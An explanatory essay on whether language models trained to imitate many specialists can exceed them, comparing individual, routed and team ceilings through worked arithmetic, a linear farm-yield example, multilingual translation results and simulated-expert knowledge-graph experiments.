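# Superhuman breadth: can a model that imitates every specialist exceed them all?

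## The question and three ways to measure "better than human"

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text that people have written. Its many authors mostly write about what they know. Hydrologists write about rivers, tax lawyers about trusts, and nurses about wounds. A model that learned to write like each author on that author's own subject would cover more subjects than any human does, though it might be no better than a human in any one of them. Whether such a model counts as "superhuman" depends partly on whom it has to beat, and also on whether it can combine what separate authors knew to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

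### Why a copier might never beat its models

Imitation training teaches a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did, without rewarding it for being right. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word the author wrote. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the average penalty is called cross-entropy. The penalty depends on what authors wrote, not on whether it is true, so if most authors misdate a battle, the model lowers its penalty by misdating it too.

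Reinforcement learning instead rewards outputs that succeed, whether or not a person would have produced them. Many current chatbots have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so their successes are not necessarily evidence of what imitation alone can do.

A demonstrator is a person whose text or behaviour the model learns to imitate. The demonstrator ceiling is the claim that an imitator cannot perform better than its demonstrators, and it has an obvious appeal, since a perfect copy of a mediocre chess player plays mediocre chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved one version of it. They imagine k experts and a long list of questions, with one expert, picked at random with equal chances, answering each question. A model with unlimited data then minimises its penalty by matching the average of the experts' behaviour:

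f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Because the expected score is a weighted sum over answers, a model that averages the experts' probabilities gets the average of their expected scores. That average cannot exceed the highest expert's score, so at least one expert scores at least as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues call the opposite outcome, in which a model scores above its best single demonstrator, "transcendence."

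The proof rests on two assumptions, and relaxing either one allows the model to exceed its demonstrators. The first is that the model answers by drawing at random from its predicted probabilities. Engineers can lower a setting called temperature to make the model favour its most probable answer, and near zero it gives that answer almost every time. This amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. The researchers attribute this to stronger players' moves varying less, which leaves fewer scattered blunders for a vote to cancel. They also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

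The other assumption, that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, matters more for breadth and is false of real writing. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a probability g(i|x) that expert i answers question x, so a lawyer can be more likely than a cryptographer to write about law. A model that imitates whoever usually writes on a topic will then tend to sound like a specialist on every topic, which no single specialist can do.

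### Why no person covers every field

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that people are becoming more specialised because knowledge accumulates, while each new researcher begins with none of it. Newcomers therefore have more and more to learn before they can add anything. They can train for longer or master a smaller area, and in either case each of them can do less alone. Those who specialise more narrowly need colleagues to supply the knowledge they lack. Consistent with this argument, Jones found that over time inventors made their first invention at a later age, specialised more and worked more often in teams.

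Those trends could have other causes. Teams might have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, for instance. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a cleaner test, because it suddenly released mathematics that had been hidden from the rest of the world. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some subfields of theoretical mathematics and weak in others. If the burden of knowledge drives teamwork, teams should have grown most in the subfields that received the most new material, and after 1990 they did. Scholars in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. The evidence comes from a single, unusual discipline, but cheaper travel would not obviously make teams grow more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the others.

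The further a researcher's new paper is from their earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. The same holds for patents. Jones (2026) described this "pivot penalty", which Hill and colleagues had measured, in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The penalty was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s. Researchers choose when to move, and some may move because their old line of work had stopped producing results, so the penalty probably reflects several effects. Its steepening still fits Einstein's 1932 remark, which Jones quotes, that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited".

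Jones contrasts this with AI systems trained on nearly all available text, which have far more knowledge to draw on. He treats invention as largely combining existing knowledge in new ways, so broader knowledge ought to help. But a system can have broad knowledge without combining it well.

### Three ceilings

Suppose a group of people and a model take the same test. Let rₓ(fᵢ) be person i's expected score on question x, and let Eₓ denote the average over all questions.

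The individual ceiling is the average score of the best single demonstrator:

maxᵢ Eₓ[rₓ(fᵢ)]

The definition of transcendence uses this standard. One person has to take the whole test, including the parts they know nothing about.

The routed ceiling is the average score if each question goes to the demonstrator best equipped to answer it:

Eₓ[maxᵢ rₓ(fᵢ)]

The two formulas differ only in whether they choose the best person before or after averaging, and the routed ceiling is never lower. On each question, the best-equipped person scores at least as well as anyone else. Averaging over all the questions preserves that inequality, so routing does at least as well on the whole test as any one person, including the person with the highest average. The two ceilings are equal only if one person is best, or tied for best, on essentially every question, so specialisation makes the routed ceiling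 higher.

In a simple example, three specialists take a test with equal numbers of questions from their three fields. Each has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in their own field and a 40% chance in the other two.

| Who answers | Law | Cryptography | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 40% | 40% | 56.7% |
| Cryptographer | 40% | 90% | 40% | 56.7% |
| Doctor | 40% | 40% | 90% | 56.7% |
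| Best-equipped person for each question | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The model's overall score is more than 28 points higher than any person's, but it scores lower than each specialist in that specialist's own field. Imitation alone could produce such a model. If each field's specialist wrote nine-tenths of the text in that field and the other two wrote the rest, a faithful imitator would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% in every field. If all three wrote equal shares of the text in every field, it would score 56.7% and beat nobody overall, as the proof by Zhang and colleagues requires.

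The individual ceiling can be very low. If the test covered fifty fields, with one specialist for each, every specialist's average would fall to 41%. A model scoring 45% in all fifty would then transcend its demonstrators while scoring half as much as the relevant specialist in each field. The mix of questions also matters. If nine-tenths of the original three-field test were law and the rest were divided between the other two fields, the lawyer would average 85% and match the model. A claim that a model outscored every human on a broad test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many fields the test covered and in what proportions.

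The team ceiling is the score the same demonstrators get when they can reason together. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer working out whether an embargo on an algorithm would be legal. Sending the question to whichever of them is better equipped does not help much, because the lawyer may not understand what the algorithm does and the cryptographer may not know the law.

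Suppose the three-field test also has a fourth group of questions, the same size as each of the others, that need knowledge from two fields at once, and each specialist has only a 10% chance of answering them correctly. The individual ceiling drops to 45% and the routed ceiling to 70%. If the specialists can answer 60% of the joint questions by talking to each other, and do no worse on the rest, the team ceiling is 82.5%. If the 85% model does no better than a lone specialist on the joint questions, it averages about 66%, which is far above the individual ceiling but below the routed ceiling. If it matches the team's 60% on the joint questions, it averages about 79%, which is above the routed ceiling but below the team ceiling.

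The team ceiling can't be calculated from the members' separate scores, so someone has to measure it by having them work together. It need not be higher than the routed ceiling, because people in a badly run meeting can lose an answer that one of them had at the start. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) cites research in which people in large groups, under certain conditions, generated fewer ideas, recalled less of what they had learned and rejected outside views more often.

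### Cunningham's four grades

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) defines four grades of superhuman performance by comparing a computer's average squared error with human benchmarks. The "weak" grade requires an error no larger than the average person's, and the "medium" grade requires one no larger than that of the averaged human answer, such as the mean of a crowd's guesses at a weight. The "strong" grade requires the computer to match or beat the best person overall, and the "super-strong" grade requires it to match or beat the best person on each question. Strong corresponds to the individual ceiling and super-strong to the routed ceiling, except that Cunningham measures errors instead of scores and accepts a tie, whereas transcendence requires a strict win.

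Super-strong is a more demanding standard than it may sound. The 90% in the table comes from sending each question to the specialist in its field. Suppose the three specialists hold fixed beliefs, some right and some wrong, and their mistakes are independent. All three would be wrong on only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of the questions, so picking the best answer to each question would score 96.4%. Assigning questions by field could not be relied on to reach that score.

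Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades by cancelling noise and collecting specialists' knowledge. The collecting works only if people write mainly about what they know, because a model that imitates the usual authors on a topic will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. He argues that super-strong performance requires more than this. A model might fill in answers that lie between what different people know, a possibility he also works out in a small linear model. It might also start from better assumptions about how the world is structured, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state. None of the four grades corresponds to the team ceiling, since even the super-strong benchmark is made of answers that people gave separately.

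### Breadth and synthesis

Breadth is performance at a specialist's level in many fields at once. Synthesis is answering a question that needs knowledge from several demonstrators, none of whom has all of it. A model can have breadth without synthesis. Comparing a model with the individual ceiling doesn't distinguish the two, because breadth alone is enough to exceed that ceiling.

The routed ceiling is a better measure, but a model can still exceed it without synthesis. In every field of the original three-field test, the specialists' average chance of a right answer is 56.7%. If their mistakes are momentary slips, different each time, the right answer is therefore also the most common one. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, ten points above the routed ceiling, without combining the lawyer's knowledge with the doctor's. Good evidence of synthesis therefore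 has to come from questions that no demonstrator could answer alone, however many attempts each one had.

Breadth alone counts as superhuman under the individual ceiling but not under the routed ceiling, because an institution with enough specialists and a good way to direct questions to them already has the same breadth. The burden of knowledge suggests that individual humans will keep doing worse in the first comparison as fields multiply. The right standard depends on whether the model would replace a single adviser or a university. Whether synthesis happens is an empirical question. Testing it requires cases in which we know the separate pieces of knowledge and who holds each one, and in which the training text did not already contain the combined answer.

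## A worked example with two observers and one learner

Cunningham's essay contains a small mathematical model in which a learner that imitates two people can answer a question that neither of them can. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows how the result can fail.

In the model, a question is a list of features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the answer is a weighted sum of them:

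a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₚwₚ

The weights are facts about the world that nobody sees directly. People see the answers to some questions and infer the weights from those. They then write down questions and answers, and the learner estimates the weights only from what they wrote.

Cunningham leaves the features abstract and gives no values for the weights, so this example makes up both. Each question asks how many sacks a farm plot yields above or below the average. The first feature is +1 if the farmer manured the plot and −1 if not, and the second and third are coded the same way for irrigation and weeding. The true weights are 3, 2 and 1, so a plot with all three treatments yields 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 sacks above the average.

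### What each observer can work out

Observers A and B have each seen two plots, which correspond to the questions in Cunningham's example. Both saw the plot that was manured, irrigated and weeded, (1, 1, 1), where the answer was 6. A also saw a plot that was manured and weeded but not irrigated, (1, −1, 1), where the answer was 2. B also saw a plot that was manured and irrigated but not weeded, (1, 1, −1), where the answer was 4.

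A's two plots differ only in irrigation. Removing irrigation changes that term from +w₂ to −w₂, so the gap of 4 sacks is twice w₂, and A correctly concludes that w₂ is 2. But A has never seen manuring or weeding vary, and knows only that their weights add up to 4. How A divides the 4 depends on a prior, meaning what A assumed before seeing any plots. Cunningham gives everyone the same prior, in which the weights are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and equal variance. The best estimate is then the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still reproduces every observed answer:

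ŵ = Q′(QQ′)⁻¹a

Each row of Q is a question the person has seen, Q′ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and a is the list of answers. For A, the formula splits the 4 evenly and gives weights of (2, 2, 2). B can isolate the effect of weeding, which is 1, and the formula splits the remaining 5 evenly between manure and irrigation to give (2.5, 2.5, 1). Each observer has one weight right and two wrong.

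For a plot that is manured but neither irrigated nor weeded, (1, −1, −1), the true answer is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. A answers 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and B answers 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = −1.

### Fitting both records at once

The learner receives both records and applies the same formula with the same prior, after removing one copy of the shared plot because the formula does not work with a repeated row. The three distinct rows that remain are enough to determine the three weights. The learner recovers (3, 2, 1) and gives the correct answer, 0. Its advantage comes entirely from having both records, since its assumptions are no better than the observers'.

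The new question is also a combination of the old ones:

(1, −1, −1) = (1, −1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) − (1, 1, 1)

Its answer must therefore be 2 + 4 − 6 = 0. This sum uses both A's 2 and B's 4, so neither observer could do it alone. More generally, the learner can be certain of an answer only when the question is a weighted sum of questions in its records. Cunningham calls this mechanism interpolation. In this model, it produces synthesis when a question is a weighted sum of the joint records but not of either person's record alone.

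The table gives the answers for all four kinds of manured plot. For the four unmanured kinds, every sign is reversed and the errors are the same. The last column is for a different learner, which trains on guesses as well as observations.

| Manured plot | Truth | A | B | Learner given observations | Learner given guesses about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated and weeded | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
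| Weeded only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Irrigated only | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |

The better observer, B, has an average squared error of 0.5. Sending each question to whichever observer is closer to the truth reduces the error to 0.25, and all the remaining error comes from the last plot. The learner given observations has no error, which passes the routed ceiling but not the team ceiling. If A tells B that irrigation is worth 2 and B tells A that weeding is worth 1, both can subtract 3 from 6, find that manure is worth 3, and answer 0.

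With only one observer, the demonstrator ceiling holds exactly. Cunningham shows that if a single person writes down everything they have seen, a learner with the same prior ends up with the same weights and gives the same answer to every question, right or wrong. If the person leaves something out, the learner usually does worse. If A had recorded only the unirrigated plot, the learner would estimate the fully treated plot at two-thirds of a sack above the average instead of 6 sacks.

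Cunningham's general result implies that if two observers record everything, the learner's expected error on any question is no larger than either observer's. This expected error is an average over all the worlds the prior allows, so an observer can still be lucky in a particular world. If the true weights had been (2, 2, 2), A would have been right about every plot on the farm after seeing two of them.

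### When the observers also write down guesses

So far, A and B have written only about plots they have seen. Suppose instead that both write an answer for every kind of plot and present their guesses and observations alike. Cunningham conjectures that the learner would then arrive at the average of the two people's weights, though he had not confirmed that each person would count for exactly half. For an ordinary least-squares fit, they do. When both people answer every possible question, each feature varies independently of the others, so the best fit to the pooled answers is the plain average of the two separate fits. (Putting the prior back in shrinks that average slightly towards zero.)

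The averaged weights are (2.25, 2.25, 1.5), so the learner's answer for the new plot is −1.5. The learner also does worse than A on A's own evidence, giving 1.5 for the unirrigated plot where A knew the answer was 2. Its overall error of 0.875 is lower than the average of the two observers' errors, 1.25, but higher than B's. The text still contains everything A and B knew, but the learner has averaged that knowledge with their guesses.

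A language model would make a slightly different error. It predicts probabilities for answers, so it would learn to output −2 half the time and −1 the other half, but never −1.5. Nothing would train it to output 0, since nobody wrote that answer.

Real writing falls somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each observer writes nine times about each plot they have seen and once about each of the other manured plots. The least-squares fit now gives about −0.7 for the new plot, which is closer to the truth than either observer's estimate. Its average squared error over the four manured plots is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 from routing, so in this example a modest amount of guessing weakens synthesis but doesn't eliminate its advantage.

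This is why Cunningham's account depends on people writing mainly about what they know. For the same reason, he sees a possible drawback in the common training stage where models learn from answers written by paid raters. This stage improves most test scores, but most raters are not experts, and imitating them could make a model less likely to use experts' niche knowledge.

A learner might protect itself by estimating who is reliable about what. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that estimates each demonstrator's skill in each situation as it learns, without being told who is skilled. In tests on robot control, simple grid worlds and chess, it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, and could outperform even the best demonstrator. But the method needs data that contain some sign of which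 behaviour is weak. On the farm, each observer's guesses fit that observer's own observations perfectly. The learner can see that the two disagree about the unirrigated plot, but nothing in their answers shows which of them has been there.

### When the learner keeps its authors apart

The learner can also fail when every written answer is true. Cunningham does not derive this case, but it follows from his model if the learner can see who wrote each answer. The learner can then estimate separate weights from A's and B's records, and it arrives at the same weights the observers did, (2, 2, 2) and (2.5, 2.5, 1). When asked about the new plot, it predicts A's answer, −2, or B's answer, −1. It still cannot answer the question itself, even though it has the same four observations as the learner that answered 0.

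This learner can match the routed ceiling if it is good at picking the right author for each question. It can't exceed that ceiling, because faithful copies of A and B contain their respective mistaken weights, and storing both copies does not produce (3, 2, 1). A learner finds the correct weights only when it has to fit a single account of the world to what both observers saw.

Whether training favours one account or several depends on what people write. If A and B record only observations, both kinds of learner reproduce the training answers perfectly, so the training error gives no reason to prefer either. A preference for simpler explanations would favour the single account, which needs three weights instead of six. If A and B instead sign guesses about everything, separate copies predict every guess exactly, while the best single set of weights has a mean squared error of 0.375. A learner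 that only has to predict its authors should then model them separately.

A more capable learner might do both. The forum post *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?* sketches several possibilities, labelled as speculation after less than an hour's thought. They range from a lookup table that works out who is writing and runs a separate model of that person, to a system with one broad model of the world and an ability to work out what a given writer knows. On the farm, the latter would hold the weights (3, 2, 1). When asked to continue A's text, it would still say −2, as A would, which would hide its greater knowledge.

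The wording of the prompt could then determine which answer the model gives. Cunningham compares the prompts "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If a model had learned a regularity in the planets' movements that no astronomer knew about, he would expect it to answer the question as an astronomer would, errors included, but to use the regularity to complete the observation, because the sky determines what an observer records. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* makes a similar argument from history. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler relied on Brahe's data to discover that the planets move in ellipses. A learner that could predict Brahe's figures well enough would have to capture something Brahe did not know. The case shows that written records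 can contain more than their author understood, although extracting it from Brahe's data required someone of Kepler's ability.

Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can fit one account to scattered text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained models on documents that each held only part of the evidence for a hidden fact. One model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris. Others were trained only on individual coin flips and could identify whether the coin was biased, or on single inputs and outputs of a function and could write down its definition. The models did this without writing out any intermediate reasoning. In these tests, however, the evidence pointed to one underlying fact, and the models did not have to distinguish between authors with conflicting beliefs.

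### Where the farm is too simple

The learner's answer of 0 is correct because the effects of the treatments add together. Suppose instead that weeds do extra harm on dry ground, so that a plot that is neither irrigated nor weeded loses another 5 sacks. Neither observer has seen such a plot, so their records stay the same and the learner still predicts 0. The true answer is now −5, and A, who knew least about the farm, comes closest with −2. Cunningham suggests extending the model to include effects that depend on pairs of features, but has not worked out the result. With three features, this would add three weights, and the three different plots in the records could not determine all six.

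The records also have to be true. If B misremembers 4 sacks as 5, the learner's answer becomes 2 + 5 − 6 = 1, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from the records. If every record instead contains a small, independent random error of the same size, the error in the new answer has two and a half times the variance of the error in a single record, because the learner has to add and subtract several records. Combined answers are therefore less reliable than the facts behind them, unless many people have reported each fact.

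The farm example also has only three weights. Cunningham's general model assumes far more weights than any person has observations, so nobody ever learns them all. Two records would then determine only some combinations of the weights, and the learner would fall back on its prior for the rest, as A and B did. Cunningham notes that interesting questions have a very large number of dimensions and that most kinds of model generalise badly on them. He credits the success of recent language models largely to their architecture, which the example leaves out.

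### Languages without a common speaker

Cunningham offers two examples of tasks that a language model may be able to do and no person can. One is changing style, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a television episode. This is weak evidence of synthesis, because plenty of people know both Shakespeare and television, though they may write worse sonnets.

The other is translating between two languages when nobody speaks both. Here the knowledge really is divided, closely matching the farm example. One bilingual person connects the first language to English, another connects English to the second, and English corresponds to the plot that both observers saw. However, Cunningham was unsure whether this happens. He describes it in one part of the essay as something language models do, but says in another that he knows of no explicit confirmation. He also had not found a clear-cut question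 that a language model can answer accurately and no human can. Part of the difficulty is that many tests use human answers as the correct ones, so they can't show whether a model did better.

Machine translation had already provided a partial test. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a model on translations from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, then had it translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 21.6, and a version trained on both pairs in both directions scored 24.8. Translating through English, with a separate model for each step, scored 30.9. Spanish and Japanese are much less alike than Portuguese and Spanish, and a larger model translating from Spanish to Japanese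 scored 9.1 directly and 18.0 through English.

The models had therefore combined what they learned from separate sets of translations, but they did worse than two systems working in sequence, which is the machine equivalent of A and B conferring. The researchers also examined the models' internal representations of sentences. A model trained on English, Japanese and Korean grouped sentences by meaning, whatever the language. The Portuguese and Spanish model did so only partially. Many of its direct translations sat in a separate region, and those tended to score lower. The farm example suggests roughly this result, since combining the records works to the extent that the learner has a single account of what the sentences mean. However, the correlation between separation and lower scores was moderate, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

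Many people speak both Portuguese and Spanish, so some humans could already do the task in this test. A later test set, FLORES-200, contains translations of the same 3,001 English sentences into 201 other languages. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) points out that translations can therefore be scored in all 40,602 directions between these languages. Nobody has to speak both languages in a pair, because a reference translation already exists in each. The translation model in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) was trained without examples for 38,162 of these directions. On those it averaged 35.4 on chrF++, another measure of overlap with a reference, compared with 39.5 on the directions it had trained on. The two groups contain different languages, so the gap does not isolate the effect of missing examples. With that many pairs, there are almost certainly some that no one speaks fluently, but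 the paper does not identify them.

The most extensive recent system does not settle the matter either. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report above-chance results translating from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, but the quality is often low. They estimate that their best model usually conveys a sentence's core meaning in English for only about 440 of the source languages, and they could not determine how many target languages it handles well enough. Their tests without English usually paired a smaller language with a major one from the same country, such as Basque with Spanish. Those pairs are the most likely to have bilingual speakers.

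The translation results lend Cunningham's example some support, but they concern a task that two bilinguals can do together through a language they share. Cunningham has since described the general limit more cautiously. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) argues that models trained on human judgement can solve problems up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond, and he depicts such a model as matching the best available specialist on each task. This is the routed ceiling, which a learner can exceed in his linear model. He expects new knowledge to come mainly from models trained against the real world, for example by reinforcement learning. He allows some exceptions for imitation and cites Abreu and colleagues, who tested imitation with simulated experts whose knowledge they controlled.

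## Simulated specialists writing about a fictional world

With real text, nobody can say exactly what each author knew, so Abreu and colleagues invented both the authors and the world they write about. They began with a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini replace its names with made-up ones. In this "knowledge graph", each point is an entity, such as a person or a country, and each link is a fact connecting two entities. The graph has about 25,000 entities, 54,500 facts and 39 types of relation, such as sibling or place of death. Since the names are fictional, a model can learn the facts only from the simulated experts' writing.

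Each expert has a personal version of the graph, which can contain both true and false facts. The researchers made the false ones by swapping an entity in a true fact for another of the same type, so an expert might name the wrong country for someone's citizenship but would never name an occupation instead. They also used a clustering algorithm to divide the facts into 5,000 potential areas of expertise, with about 11 facts in each.

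Each paragraph of training text gives one expert's account of one entity. A program picks the entity at random from the expert's graph and writes the facts attached to it in fixed patterns, such as "The sibling of Nerythra is Glyndorath". The researchers then trained an existing model to imitate these paragraphs. In all but the hardest test, they used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They measured accuracy by removing the final name from true facts and counting how often the model filled in exactly the right name. When several names were correct, any of them counted.

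The researchers used this world to study three ways an imitator might beat its experts. In skill denoising, all the experts write about the same questions, and the model benefits because their separate mistakes cancel out. In skill selection, experts write mostly about different things, and the model follows whoever knows the subject. Skill generalisation is a form of synthesis, because it concerns questions that never appear in the training text and that no expert could answer.

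### Cancelling independent mistakes

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random subset of the facts, and all the subsets were the same size. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts would give the right answer and the other 80 would spread their mistakes over many different names, so the right answer could still be the most common one. When the model sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

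The vote needs many experts because each one's beliefs are fixed. An expert who is wrong about Nerythra's sibling writes the same wrong name every time, so more text from that expert doesn't help. An imitator can improve on a single author only if the author's mistakes vary. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature is enough to produce that improvement when they do.

The idea came from chess, where Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Maia 1, a program trained to imitate players rated between 1100 and 1200, played at about 1500. Their chess models later showed the same benefit from voting. All the players were attempting the same task, so this benefit is not an example of breadth.

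Zhang and colleagues proved that voting can produce breadth across several fields in one special case, where each expert is right in one field and answers completely at random in the others. On a medical question, the doctor's answer then stands out because everyone else's guesses are scattered. But people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, and the vote can return that instead.

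Krestnikov (2026) examined how much the pattern of mistakes matters in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each mathematics problem in the training text appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the mistakes were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem. A model that merely matched the frequencies of correct and incorrect solutions would give half its probability to the correct one.

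When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59%. Smaller models showed no such preference on the same text. The figure would have been 78% if Krestnikov had counted only the one wrong solution that appeared in the text. Most of that apparent advantage arises because the model can't predict which random mistake will appear, so it spreads its probability over many.

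The 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over the consistent false rule's in 49% of comparisons, which amounts to no preference. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they favoured it in 90%. The contrast between random and consistent mistakes also appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation. Models slightly preferred the truth to that rule, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The problems are artificial, but the results suggest that imitation offers little protection against an error that many authors share.

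### Following whoever writes most

In the selection test, each expert had a separate level of accuracy in each of the 5,000 areas. Averaged over the whole graph, every expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting called α controlled how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. If s is an expert's accuracy in an area, the chance that the expert writes down a given fact from that area when describing an entity is:

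p = αs + (1 − α)

When α is 1, experts never write about areas they know nothing about. When α is 0.8, the lowest value in the test, they write down 20% of the facts in those areas and all the facts in areas they know perfectly.

Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. With enough experts, it came close to 100%, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. The number of experts matters partly because at least one of them has to know each fact. If each expert knows a random 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 experts knows a particular fact is 63%. With 1,000 experts, the largest number in the test, the chance is above 99.99%.

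A model with near-perfect accuracy in this test reproduces almost a hundred times as many facts as any one of its experts knows. This puts it far above the individual ceiling purely through breadth. It cannot exceed the routed ceiling, because practically every fact is already known to at least one expert.

Abreu and colleagues also derived a condition for the case of two experts, a and b. Let rₐ and r_b be their expected scores on a question, and let gₐ and g_b be the shares of the text on that question that each of them wrote. If the model draws its answers from its predicted probabilities, it can beat both experts only if:

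E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who writes more about a question must tend to answer it better. Questions count more when the two experts differ widely in both skill and output.

The proof starts from the model's expected score on a question, which is gₐrₐ + g_br_b. Because the shares gₐ and g_b add up to 1, the model's lead over a is g_b(r_b − rₐ), and its lead over b is gₐ(rₐ − r_b). The model beats both experts only if both leads are positive on average, so their sum, which is the expression in the condition, must be positive too.

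A model can meet the condition and still score below the best specialist. Suppose a test is half law and half medicine. A lawyer scores 90% on law and 80% on medicine, while a doctor scores 40% on law and 90% on medicine. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and half of the medical text, and the doctor writes the rest, the condition holds. But the model averages 82.5%, which is better than the doctor's 65% and worse than the lawyer's 85%. The lawyer is good at both subjects, so the doctor's text puts the model only 5 points above the lawyer on medicine, while putting it 10 points below on law.

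The condition also doesn't apply to a model that always gives its most probable answer. Such a model can beat two experts who write equally about everything, as long as their answers outside their own fields are random.

This complicates the selection test. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to succeed when non-experts share misconceptions. But the false facts in the test come from the same kind of random swap as in the denoising test, and nothing in the procedure they describe makes experts share those false facts. Voting may therefore account for some of the accuracy.

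Shared misconceptions would require experts to keep much more strictly to writing about what they know. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a fact and the other 99 all believe the same falsehood. With α at 0.8, the 99 would write the falsehood about 20 times for each time the specialist wrote the truth, and the model would learn to repeat the falsehood. The truth becomes the most probable answer only when α is above about 0.99. If one expert in ten knows the fact, α must still be above about 0.89. Adding more experts in the same proportions makes no difference, because the ratio of false to true statements stays the same.

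A model might cope better if it gave more weight to authors who seem reliable. The simulation could not test this because its paragraphs don't identify their authors. *Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some evidence from a different setting, where researchers trained models on synthetic documents designed to implant particular beliefs. Editing the documents to make the people and institutions behind the claims seem more or less credible had little effect on what the models learned, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat. If ordinary training works the same way, how often people repeat what an expert wrote affects what a model learns much more than the expert's reputation does.

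### Joining facts that no expert holds together

Selection cannot help when no expert knows the answer. To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert complete knowledge of a single area and had them write only true facts. They then asked two-hop questions, which link two facts through a shared item. If one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

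For this test the researchers used a larger model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and on up to 80,000 two-hop sentences, each joining two facts that belonged to the same expert. These sentences taught the model the format and gave it examples of combining facts. The researchers then tested it on about 65,000 questions that crossed from one expert's area to another's. None of these questions had appeared in training.

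| Method | Correct answers to cross-expert questions |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: pick an entity directly linked to the starting one | 9% |
| Shortcut: give the most common answer for the last relation | 20% |
| Model trained on fixed sentence patterns | 34% |
| Model trained on varied phrasing | 37% |
| Model that writes out the middle step | 62% |

The two shortcuts show how well a model could do without combining facts. For 9% of the questions, a single fact also connects the first and last entities, so a model might get the answer by association. A model using the other shortcut would ignore most of the question. Asked who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, it would name whoever appears most often as a head of government.

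All the models completed single facts almost perfectly, so the low scores reflect difficulty in combining facts, not gaps in knowledge. The 34% result may overstate how often the model combined facts. If it gave the most common answer whenever it failed to combine them, and that guess was right 20% of the time, it would have combined them on only about 18% of the questions.

Even so, the simulated experts could only guess at these questions on their own, so a score well above guessing exceeds the routed ceiling and is evidence of synthesis. The team ceiling is 100%, because the expert who knows where Glimmerhold died can tell the other.

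Accuracy on the cross-expert questions rose steadily as the researchers added more two-hop examples from within single areas. Abreu and colleagues explain this with a simplified argument about lookup tables. A learner could store every two-hop example separately, which takes one entry per example. It could instead store the single facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of space for the lookup procedure. With enough examples, the second method takes less space. A learner biased toward simple solutions would then adopt it, and could also answer cross-expert questions.

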